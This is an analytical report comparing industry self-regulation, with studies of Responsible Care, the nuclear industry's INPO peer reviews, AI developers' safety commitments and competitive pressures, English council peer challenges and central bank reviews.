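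The programme had more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but in its first decade it never did. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the Responsible Care program reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used public records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

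The companies that joined were dirtier than average for their line of business, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year on the researchers' scale, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. From the years before the programme began to the years after, non-members sped up their yearly emission cuts by about 11 percentage points, and members by about two.

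A second model, which controls for lasting differences between companies, showed no significant effect in either direction. It is therefore hard to claim that Responsible Care did harm, but neither model showed a benefit. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised large improvements that the programme had not caused.

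Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, object that companies may join for reasons that also affect their pollution. A company that finds it hard to clean up might join to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it is. To avoid this problem, they looked at regulatory pressure on a company's other plants. If local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, but those rules don't directly affect its plant in Louisiana. They still found no benefit, and their final estimate was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year.

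Accidents, unlike emissions, seem to have fallen. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. One possible reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and stops production, while other people bear most of the harm from routine emissions. The company's own benefit in the earlier adoption inequality would then be larger for accidents. Neither study tests this explanation, but it would imply that AI developers adopt advice more readily when it protects their own systems than when it protects only outsiders.

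### Certification without much effect

In 2002, the association decided to add outside certification, which became mandatory in 2005. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, says that independent auditors visit a company's headquarters and plants, and that the company must renew its certificate every three years. If self-assessment had been the programme's main weakness, certification should have helped.

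Two studies covering 1996 to 2010 found no sign that third-party certification made a voluntary industry programme more effective. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compares 821 plants inside and outside the programme and reports no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) reports no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

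Responsible Care's certification may have come too late to add much. Quality Digest reports that 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002, because the law had come to require more of it. The certifiers check whether a company has a working management system, not what its plants emit. Companies probably hire the certifiers themselves, since Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market where the audited party didn't hire the auditor.

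The yearly compliance check that Anthropic has promised is more like this certification than like Gujarat's audits, because Anthropic commissions the check itself and limits it to procedure. The chemical industry's experience gives little reason to expect such a check to make models safer, though it could catch a missed deadline.

### How nuclear operators criticise each other

The nuclear industry is the most encouraging example of competitors submitting to outside criticism. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their plants. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

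INPO's own experts and staff from other power companies review each reactor about every two years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. They look at how people run the plant as well as the equipment, so the reviews are fairly close to governance reviews. They record any large enough gap as an "area for improvement", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

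The public doesn't see the reports, so the pressure must come from within the industry. INPO gives plants numerical grades. In a set of slides, Ellis, a former INPO president, lists the grades among the reasons it works, along with pressure from the rest of the industry and the involvement of chief executives, who attend inspection debriefs and an industry conference. King and Lenox point out that exposing a poor performer in a closed meeting of chief executives can still embarrass it. INPO can also take a problem to a company's board. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, pressure from INPO can lead to changes of leadership or a shutdown.

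Poor grades also raise what a plant pays for insurance. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor. The blogger Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance, and attributes this to the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that makes reactor owners share the cost of a severe accident at any one plant. If that is right, each company has a direct financial reason to care how well its competitors run their reactors.

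INPO can also turn to a regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC an assessment it had made of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Even rare referrals let managers know that INPO can involve the NRC. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling, and the commission's co-chair said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

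This support may now be weakening. The NRC plans fewer inspections, and Nieh has partly justified the plan by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. But if that culture depends on managers fearing the regulator, fewer inspections could make self-regulation less effective.

It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made nuclear power. Camacho describes a 1998 MIT modelling study that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to INPO. But every utility joined, so there are no similar US plants outside INPO for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying the chemical industry, where many companies stayed out of Responsible Care. The evidence for INPO's reputation is therefore weaker than the evidence for the disappointing findings about Responsible Care.

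### What makes rivals listen

Nuclear utilities and chemical companies both believed that one company's accident would hurt its whole industry. The NRC partly attributes utilities' acceptance of INPO's authority to this belief, and the chemical companies had polls that supported it. The belief was enough to make companies join self-regulation programs, but in the chemical industry it didn't make them cut pollution faster. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that when a whole industry suffers for a failure, each company is tempted to let the others do the work. Poor performers can also join to hide among better ones.

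A regulator or campaign group that can punish broken promises makes this harder. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, reports that effective programmes rely on a regulator or campaign group to discipline members, and usually have impartial compliance checks too. The Gujarat results fit this finding, since better information changed behaviour mainly at plants that faced severe penalties. King and Lenox add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation reduced competition between them. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs had less reason to fear losing customers to a rival.

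| Condition | Chemical companies, 1990s | Nuclear utilities | AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts all | Yes, through public opinion | Yes, through public opinion and shared liability | Partly |
| Weak competition for customers | No | Largely, when INPO began | No |
| Regular outside checks | No | About every two years | At some companies, by invitation |
| Regulator acts on the reviewers' findings | No formal link | Yes, including a shutdown | No formal link |
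| Insurers use the results | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| Nearly all rivals take part | No | Yes | No; four joined METR's early 2026 exercise |

Some signs suggest that an accident at one AI developer affects the others. Anthropic searched its test records after the Hugging Face break-in, and two months later executives of six companies signed the White House accord. But California sued only OpenAI, and OpenAI's customers can move to a competitor. An accident at one developer could therefore help its rivals as well as hurt them, at least until an accident is serious enough to bring restrictions on all developers.

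METR's early 2026 exercise, which gave each company a private report, is the closest AI equivalent to an INPO review. It lacks the grades that let a nuclear executive see at once that a plant has fallen behind, and METR can't call in a regulator to shut down a training run. Grades would also be harder to defend in AI because there is so little agreement on good practice.

New reactor companies may be a better comparison for AI developers than the old utilities. Many have founders from Silicon Valley, and most have never built a reactor. In April 2026, nine companies were in a federal pilot programme that aimed to have new reactors running by July 4. Camacho found that only one of them had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, which has support from Sam Altman, hoped to join. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because the company didn't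 yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

Jeff Place of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) warned that the whole industry was at risk if the nuclear community didn't work together. The utilities had accepted that argument after an accident at one of their own plants, but most of the start-ups in the pilot had not yet acted on it.

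## Competitive pressure: what AI developers' scores and commitments show

AI developers compete for customers far more than US nuclear utilities did when they agreed to criticise each other, so the developers' safety promises may depend on what their competitors are doing. Most of the evidence comes from outsiders who score developers uninvited and from the developers' own published policies. It therefore shows more about what developers promise than what they do, and very little of it concerns governance reviews.

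### Three rounds of one index

The Future of Life Institute's expert panel grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, and averages the results. A C is worth 2.0 and a B is worth 3.0. The scores below come from the summer 2025, winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the institute's *AI Safety Index* and cover the seven companies that appear in all three.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
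|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| **Average** | **1.40** | **1.64** | **1.47** |

The average rose and then lost most of the gain, but the method also changed. The number of indicators went from 33 to 35 to 37. The two added in 2026 cover safety incidents and military use, both in the area on current harms. The panel grew from six people to eight, then shrank to seven after two left and one joined. Reviewers also choose how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them grade every area. For these reasons, a change of a few hundredths in the average isn't meaningful.

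Even some of the large changes may be due more to grading than to safety. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half. In the December round, reviewers gave Chinese companies credit for practices that Chinese law requires, which could explain part of the rise. xAI's score fell partly because, for the first time, it did not return the institute's questionnaire, and returning it is one of the indicators.

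Anthropic's steady score is just as hard to interpret, because an overall grade can stay the same while a company replaces a demanding promise with several easier ones. Between the second and third rounds, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were not good enough. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, and reviewers praised the framework's detail and its plans for outside review.

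The institute's recommendation on whistleblowing policies is easier to track over time. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index with a public policy, which it had released after press reports about restrictive agreements with departing staff. The institute recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish one too. A year later, Anthropic had done so, while Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed only some details or related arrangements. So one company in four had fully adopted a fairly easy change that a rival had already made. Anthropic may not have been responding to the index, because California had passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers in the meantime.

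### Practices that rivals already have

Developers could improve their safety frameworks a good deal just by copying each other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

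A company that matched the highest score among the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where matching the highest scores would give 75% and the median company scored 20%. Only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

The 54% comes from combining the best answers from 12 companies, and such a combination will always beat a typical company, even if some of the differences are scoring errors. The scores also measure what a document commits a company to, and a company might have a risk officer that its document doesn't mention. Still, the result makes it harder to claim that a commercial developer can't make stronger commitments, because at least one competitor has already made each of them.

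It also suggests that competition isn't the only obstacle. If companies held back only for fear of falling behind, we would expect the biggest gaps in commitments that slow them down. Appointing a risk officer costs a salary but doesn't delay anything immediately. Companies that haven't appointed one may not have got to it yet, or they may worry that an officer with real authority would delay something later.

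Companies' record on an older set of promises is similar. Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence on each, up to the end of 2024. The average company scored 54%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

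Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief would need in order to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and a top score of 66.7%, the average could not exceed 21%.) A zero means the company published no adequate evidence, so some of the 11 may have had good security they preferred not to describe. Others hardly develop models of their own and had little to protect.

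The high scores need the same caution. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them, but only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect threats from its own staff. This pattern fits the prediction that companies adopt easy or profitable measures first.

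Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Members may have pushed each other to do better, and the forum has published guidance on putting such commitments into practice. But its members included the largest developers, which had the most staff to write safety documents and the most reason to expect scrutiny. Wang and colleagues don't claim that membership caused the difference. Nobody had asked the signatories to report what they changed because of a commitment, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies do so.

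### Companies an audit named, and companies it didn't

An older case shows how companies responded when outsiders criticised some of them by name. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three commercial products, from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (the Chinese company behind Face++), guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The products made very few mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

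Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after the first results came out, and added products from Amazon and Kairos. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
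| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had released better products. Amazon and Kairos could read the same results in the news and see their competitors fixing the fault, but their products still had error rates close to those in the first audit. Companies seem to have responded much less to public criticism of a rival than to criticism of themselves.

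This is good evidence for this subject, though it falls well short of an experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's error rate in 2017, so they may have improved since then. There were only five companies, and the researchers didn't choose the first three at random. The fix also made the products more accurate, which customers want, whereas they may not welcome a delay requested by a governance reviewer.

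### Promises that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic would have matching safeguards in place or delay the model until it did, whatever other companies were doing. On February 24, the company replaced these commitments with two lists, one of measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals and one of more ambitious measures it recommends to the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following the second list if other companies don't.

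Anthropic gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial had not settled the question.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved towards promoting AI and away from regulating it.
- **Requirements too hard to meet alone.** The strictest safeguards might need collective action. Anthropic cited a report by the RAND research organisation which found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible.

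Anthropic's underlying argument is that if a careful developer pauses while its competitors continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The company admits that this situation had not yet arisen, but it wanted to change the policy before the old one forced a choice.

This argument has some merit. Anthropic had kept the promises it could manage, and it says the old policy led it to develop filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It could have kept the old wording and quietly defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, which would have been worse. But every developer can make the same argument about all the others. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is hard, and Anthropic removed its promise before anyone could see whether the company would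 keep it.

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic still promises, which depends on its competitors. "Highly capable" here means past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
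| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their precautions |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

This appendix is probably the clearest evidence that competition affects a developer's willingness to slow down. Anthropic still promises to delay if no rival is close or if all close rivals are being careful. In the more likely case, where several companies are close and at least one is careless or secretive, it says it would strongly consider a delay but doesn't promise one. The danger from its own model could be the same in all of these cases.

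The promises also depend on evidence that is hard to get. Suppose four competitors are close, and each has an 80% chance of being able to show Anthropic that its precautions are strong. If these chances are independent, there is only a 41% chance that all four can do so. Outside reviewers could help, because a credible report on each company's safeguards would give the others a reason to believe that company. This is now a practical question because Anthropic says it has met its threshold.

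OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, under a clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which came ten months before Anthropic's change. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

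The conditions are sensible, but they would still let one careless company lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, blocks 90% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 40%. Larkfield could cut its own figure to 50% and remain "more protective". Its managers could argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, since anyone with bad intentions would already be using the rival's model. Stricter companies would then be slightly more protective than the least careful one, instead of staying at the level they had originally thought necessary.

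### The study of July 2026

On July 7, 2026, NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported that a new third-party review had found leading developers quietly backing away from some safety protocols. The written version of the story doesn't name the reviewers. They were probably the Future of Life Institute's panel, whose summer index came out in July with the same finding, but SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the scoring of the 12 frameworks, also updated its ratings that month.

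The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. Its staff gathered public documents and company questionnaires up to June 3, and the seven panel members graded and commented on them. The conclusion is a judgment based on reading policies, so it doesn't show whether any company released a model that it would have held back under its old rules.

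OpenAI's clause came before Anthropic's change, and Stelling and colleagues had already found in December 2025 that some companies had weakened their commitments and that several measured risk relative to competitors. Anthropic was therefore joining an existing practice, and the four cases don't form a simple chain in which each company followed the one before. Anthropic also explained its change at length and kept a public log of changes. Stelling and colleagues complain that the lack of such logs elsewhere makes it hard to tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

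### Rivals that copy a good idea

Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic hoped for this when it published its first policy in September 2023, and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies later added filters against biological weapons that resembled Anthropic's. But governments were also pressing for higher standards. The 12 frameworks that SaferAI scored followed a 2024 international summit in Seoul, where companies had promised to write them.

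The promises about outside evaluators in autumn 2026 are a cleaner case because they came so close together. After researchers had left Anthropic with warnings about its technology, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the public letter from evaluators, links to posts on the subject by the heads of five companies. The number that identifies each post encodes the time its author published it, which gives the following order:

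| Chief executive | Company | Time after Amodei's post |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | September 12, 2026 |
| Elon Musk | xAI | 1 hour |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 2½ hours |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | 9 hours |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 30 hours |

Five companies are unlikely to have reached the same view independently within 30 hours, so the others were almost certainly responding to Amodei or to each other. This fits the prediction that a company is more willing to accept once a rival has. But that prediction is about accepting burdens, and publishing a post imposes none. Refusing would have looked bad in a week when the press was full of warnings from AI researchers.

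The steps that followed were slower and less even. In late September, six companies signed the White House accord. Microsoft is not on the list of signatories in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Tom's Guide reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access and mentioned early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

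OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on November 16. It had been able to read Anthropic's terms with METR for a month by then, but it still offered less access to staff and internal messages than Anthropic had. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, recalled watching outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he said he had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's public promise, and that nobody had a good answer.

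So OpenAI quickly responded to a rival's example with a matching headline promise and, two months later, with a real but weaker programme, which was still more than it had offered before. This suggests that competition works best on the parts of a promise that outsiders can easily compare, such as whether a company has embedded evaluators, and less well on details that take longer to find out, such as whom those evaluators may talk to.

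### When slowing down together may be illegal

A company loses less by delaying a model if its rivals delay too, so joint action should make it easier to accept advice that would put a company at a disadvantage. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. No company offered to stop first. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three made their support conditional on other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

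Even talking about a slowdown carries a legal risk. On September 18, six days after Amodei's post, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

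US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to release products more slowly could count. Subscribers would be paying the same price for a service that improves less quickly. But companies can legally act alike if they haven't agreed to. If Larkfield delays a model because its own reviewers advised it, and a competitor sees this and does the same, there is normally no violation. The subscribers would have to show that the posts and speeches were part of an agreement and not just similar public statements.

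Good intentions might not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Courts have been more tolerant of industries that set common technical standards, so an agreement on how to test a model is probably much safer legally than an agreement on when to release one.

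Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help cautious lawyers approve such talks, but it would not give a company the same protection in a private lawsuit as an exemption would.

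Outside reviewers can partly solve this problem. A reviewer who works with several developers can give each the same advice in private and let each decide for itself. This becomes riskier if the reviewer shares one company's release plans with another, or tells each that the others will delay if it does, even though that assurance is what would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting. Public reports that describe each company's safeguards, without discussing future releases, seem to be the safer way for rivals to learn about each other.

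### Competition and the other explanations

Competition is one of several pressures on developers, and the others, most obviously government, often push in the same direction at the same time. Anthropic blamed the political climate for part of its February decision, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". But federal pressure can't easily explain the first promises about evaluators, because the White House accord came more than two weeks after the chief executives' posts. The accord may explain why companies went on to sign contracts, and so may a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI developers.

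In military work, it is hard to separate the influence of rivals from that of customers. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. They may have been copying each other, but they were also all considering the same very large customer. Anthropic nevertheless refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. Companies can therefore sometimes keep a promise even when doing so loses them business.

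It is harder to tell whether investors influenced the February change. Anthropic's published reasons don't mention them, but a company would be unlikely to cite them. Anthropic admits that safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Pressure from investors also overlaps with pressure from competitors, because a month's delay does more damage when shareholders have funded a company to stay ahead.

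Changed beliefs about risk explain some revisions better than competition does. Ambiguous thresholds would have troubled Anthropic even if it had no competitors. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic also stopped giving every regular employee the fully unredacted risk report and now guarantees it to at least 200 of them. Anthropic attributes this change to sensitive information and its own growth, which are enough to explain it without competition.

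The February revision suggests that competitive pressure can weaken some commitments while strengthening others. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in certain circumstances and added a requirement for outside review of some risk reports. The new requirement lets outsiders comment on Anthropic's decisions but doesn't commit the company to act. Whether the revision looks like progress or retreat therefore depends on whether one counts outside reviews or commitments to pause.

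A government order applies regardless of what a developer's rivals think. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, which had been released to the public days earlier. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. No voluntary review of either company is known to have stopped a model already on sale.

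## Public bodies: what invited reviews achieve without commercial rivals

A town council or a central bank can spend a year acting on advice without losing customers to a competitor. So if competition is the main reason AI developers reject advice, public bodies should accept much more of it. Reviews of public bodies also tend to examine how the body makes decisions, so they resemble governance reviews more than METR's checks of tests and risk reports do.

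### English councils review each other

Since 2011, councils in England have been able to invite a *corporate peer challenge* from the Local Government Association (LGA), their membership body. The LGA's annual report for 2025/26, *Corporate, finance and governance peer challenge programme*, describes the process. A team of senior councillors and officials from other councils spends up to four days on site, interviewing staff, politicians and local partners. The team reviews the council's priorities, leadership, governance and culture, finances, and capacity to improve, and gives its findings straight away. The government funds the programme, so the council pays no fee.

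The LGA's requirements after a visit are stricter than anything in Anthropic's or OpenAI's published terms. The council must publish the team's report within three months, and an action plan either with it or up to two months later. Peers return about ten months after the first visit to check progress, and the council must publish that report too. It can still reject a recommendation, but doing so goes against government guidance that every council should have such a review at least once every five years and deliver on the recommendations.

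The LGA made 72 return visits in 2025/26. On average, councils reported that they had "progressed" 94% of the actions in their plans. This measure is very loose, since an action can progress without being finished. Councils also write the action plans, so advice that a council left out of its plan wouldn't lower the score.

### What the Cardiff evaluation found

The best outside evidence on these reviews comes from Cardiff University, although the LGA commissioned it. For *Rising to the Challenge* (2017), Downe, Bottrill and Martin studied 12 councils, mostly by phoning their leaders and senior managers. They also followed one review team for four days.

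They found fairly substantial changes. Three of the 12 councils made new senior appointments because of the advice, and around half moved resources towards front-line work. These are third-level changes, to structures and budgets. One council saved £760,000 after the reviewers questioned how much it set aside each year to repay debt.

The reviewers told Oxford's city council that it had too little capacity at the top, and it cut its heads of service from 12 to seven and appointed an assistant chief executive. People there had been discussing a change for some time, and thought they might have made the same one without the review, but much more slowly. Counting the whole reorganisation as an effect of the review would therefore overstate its influence, because the review probably just brought the changes forward.

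The interviews also give some support to the idea that reviews help insiders who already want a change. One official who had served on review teams said that chief executives sometimes have an issue "they want to get past their members", meaning the elected councillors, and use an outsider to do it. Several councils said their reviewers had told them little they didn't know. Downe and colleagues suspect some were protecting their pride, since managers who said a finding surprised them would be admitting they had missed it.

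None of this isolates the effect of the reviews. Downe and colleagues thought it might be possible to compare reviewed councils with similar unreviewed ones, but not to separate a review's effect from budget cuts, elections and other causes of change. Members of an LGA board were disappointed that the evaluation contained so little quantitative evidence. In a later assessment, Shared Intelligence called the evidence for the wider programme extensive and very positive, but also raised the need for a longer-term way to collect independent evidence.

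The evaluation also describes three weaknesses that will sound familiar from AI:

- **Reports softer than the conversations.** The bluntest criticism came in private talks between the lead reviewer and the chief executive. One chief executive said the written reports "became sanitised".
- **Friendly reviewers.** Councils could suggest who might lead their review, and one chief executive admitted to the temptation to choose somebody who would "pull their punches a bit". Downe and colleagues wanted the LGA to stop councils from picking a lead reviewer with whom they had significant previous dealings.
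- **Absent councils.** Nearly a third had never held a review or signed up for one. One reviewer explained the attitude: "Why have a review when you already know you are rubbish?"

The MJ's *FOI poll 90 councils sign peer challenge* reports that the LGA declined to publish a list of the councils that had not taken part, saying it preferred "more of a carrot than a stick approach". Some councils were still holding out years later, including Dartford, which argued that it already had plenty of external challenge, according to The MJ's *Councils continue to dodge corporate peer challenge*.

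### Thurrock

Thurrock, a council in Essex, had peer challenges in 2011, 2016 and 2022, with a follow-up visit in 2018. Downe and colleagues used its 2016 review as their example of how a review can reassure a council about its performance.

From 2016, Thurrock Council borrowed large amounts, mostly from other councils, and invested the money for profit without understanding or controlling the risks. The government's inspector, Jones (2022), explained in *BVI Thurrock SoS update letter* that the income let the council's politicians put off tax rises and difficult reforms.

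The 2022 team had a better chance than most to notice. A specialist spent six days on the council's finances in December 2021, and in January the team held 37 meetings and spoke to more than 125 people. LGA's *Corporate Peer Challenge* (2022) warned that the finances were "severely challenged" and that oversight of the investments needed strengthening. But it also said the investment strategy had "served the council well in recent years", and none of its six key recommendations mentioned the investments.

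The government intervened on September 2, less than eight months later. In December, the council issued a section 114 notice, the formal warning that a council cannot pay for its planned spending. By then, Thurrock was more than £1 billion in debt. Thurrock Council's *2021-22 and 2022-23 annual governance statement* gives the dates of the intervention and the notice. A return visit after ten months would have come in November, after the government had intervened.

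It seems unfair to blame the reviewers for all of this. The LGA describes a peer challenge as neither an inspection nor an in-depth technical assessment. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Dereliction of leadership’* (2023) also reports the inspectors' finding that, when serious problems arose with several investments, senior officials and outside advisers "largely kept these matters to themselves". The council's political leaders did not learn how serious the problems were until months later, so interviewing them earlier would not have helped much.

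The inspectors also found that the council had "routinely dismissed" external criticism, according to Local Government Lawyer's *"Dereliction in leadership" and inadequate governance behind financial collapse at Thurrock*. Thurrock had no commercial rivals, but it did not want to question a source of easy income, and a company might ignore advice for the same reason.

### Two central banks

Reviews of single institutions are easier to follow than a programme covering hundreds of councils. In July 2023, the Bank of England's governing body, the Court, announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, would review how the Bank makes its economic forecasts. His report, published on April 12, 2024, made 12 recommendations (Bank of England, 2024), including that the Bank retire its "fan chart", which shows a forecast as a widening band of possible outcomes, and make more use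 of alternative scenarios.

In its *Response*, the Bank of England committed to acting on all 12 recommendations. They concerned its own models, meetings and publications, so it did not need to wait for Parliament. The reform plan was the Bank's largest since it gained independence in 1997, according to Dojan's *Bank of England to embark on largest reform since gaining independence*.

The Bank of England accepted all of Bernanke's advice, but outsiders can't readily tell how much of it the Bank has carried out. One of his suggestions was that staff should point out significant forecast errors and explain where they came from, and the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) does this. In the same month, 21 months after the review, *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) described the recommendations as ones "which we are taking forward".

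Bernanke's limited remit may also help explain why the Bank accepted all his recommendations. His review covered forecasting and related processes, and Aikman and Barwell (2026), in *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*, found that outside economists extensively discussed matters it had left out. OpenAI's limits on METR's advice about gpt-oss similarly narrowed the scope of that advice, though nothing suggests the Bank was trying to avoid awkward questions.

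Australia's review was broader and gives better numbers. Treasurer Jim Chalmers commissioned the review of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) in July 2022, and the government released its recommendations in April 2023. The three experts who conducted it made 51 recommendations, with 24 addressed to the bank, 17 to the government and 10 to both. The minister ordered the review and the bank then welcomed it, so it was not strictly an invited review.

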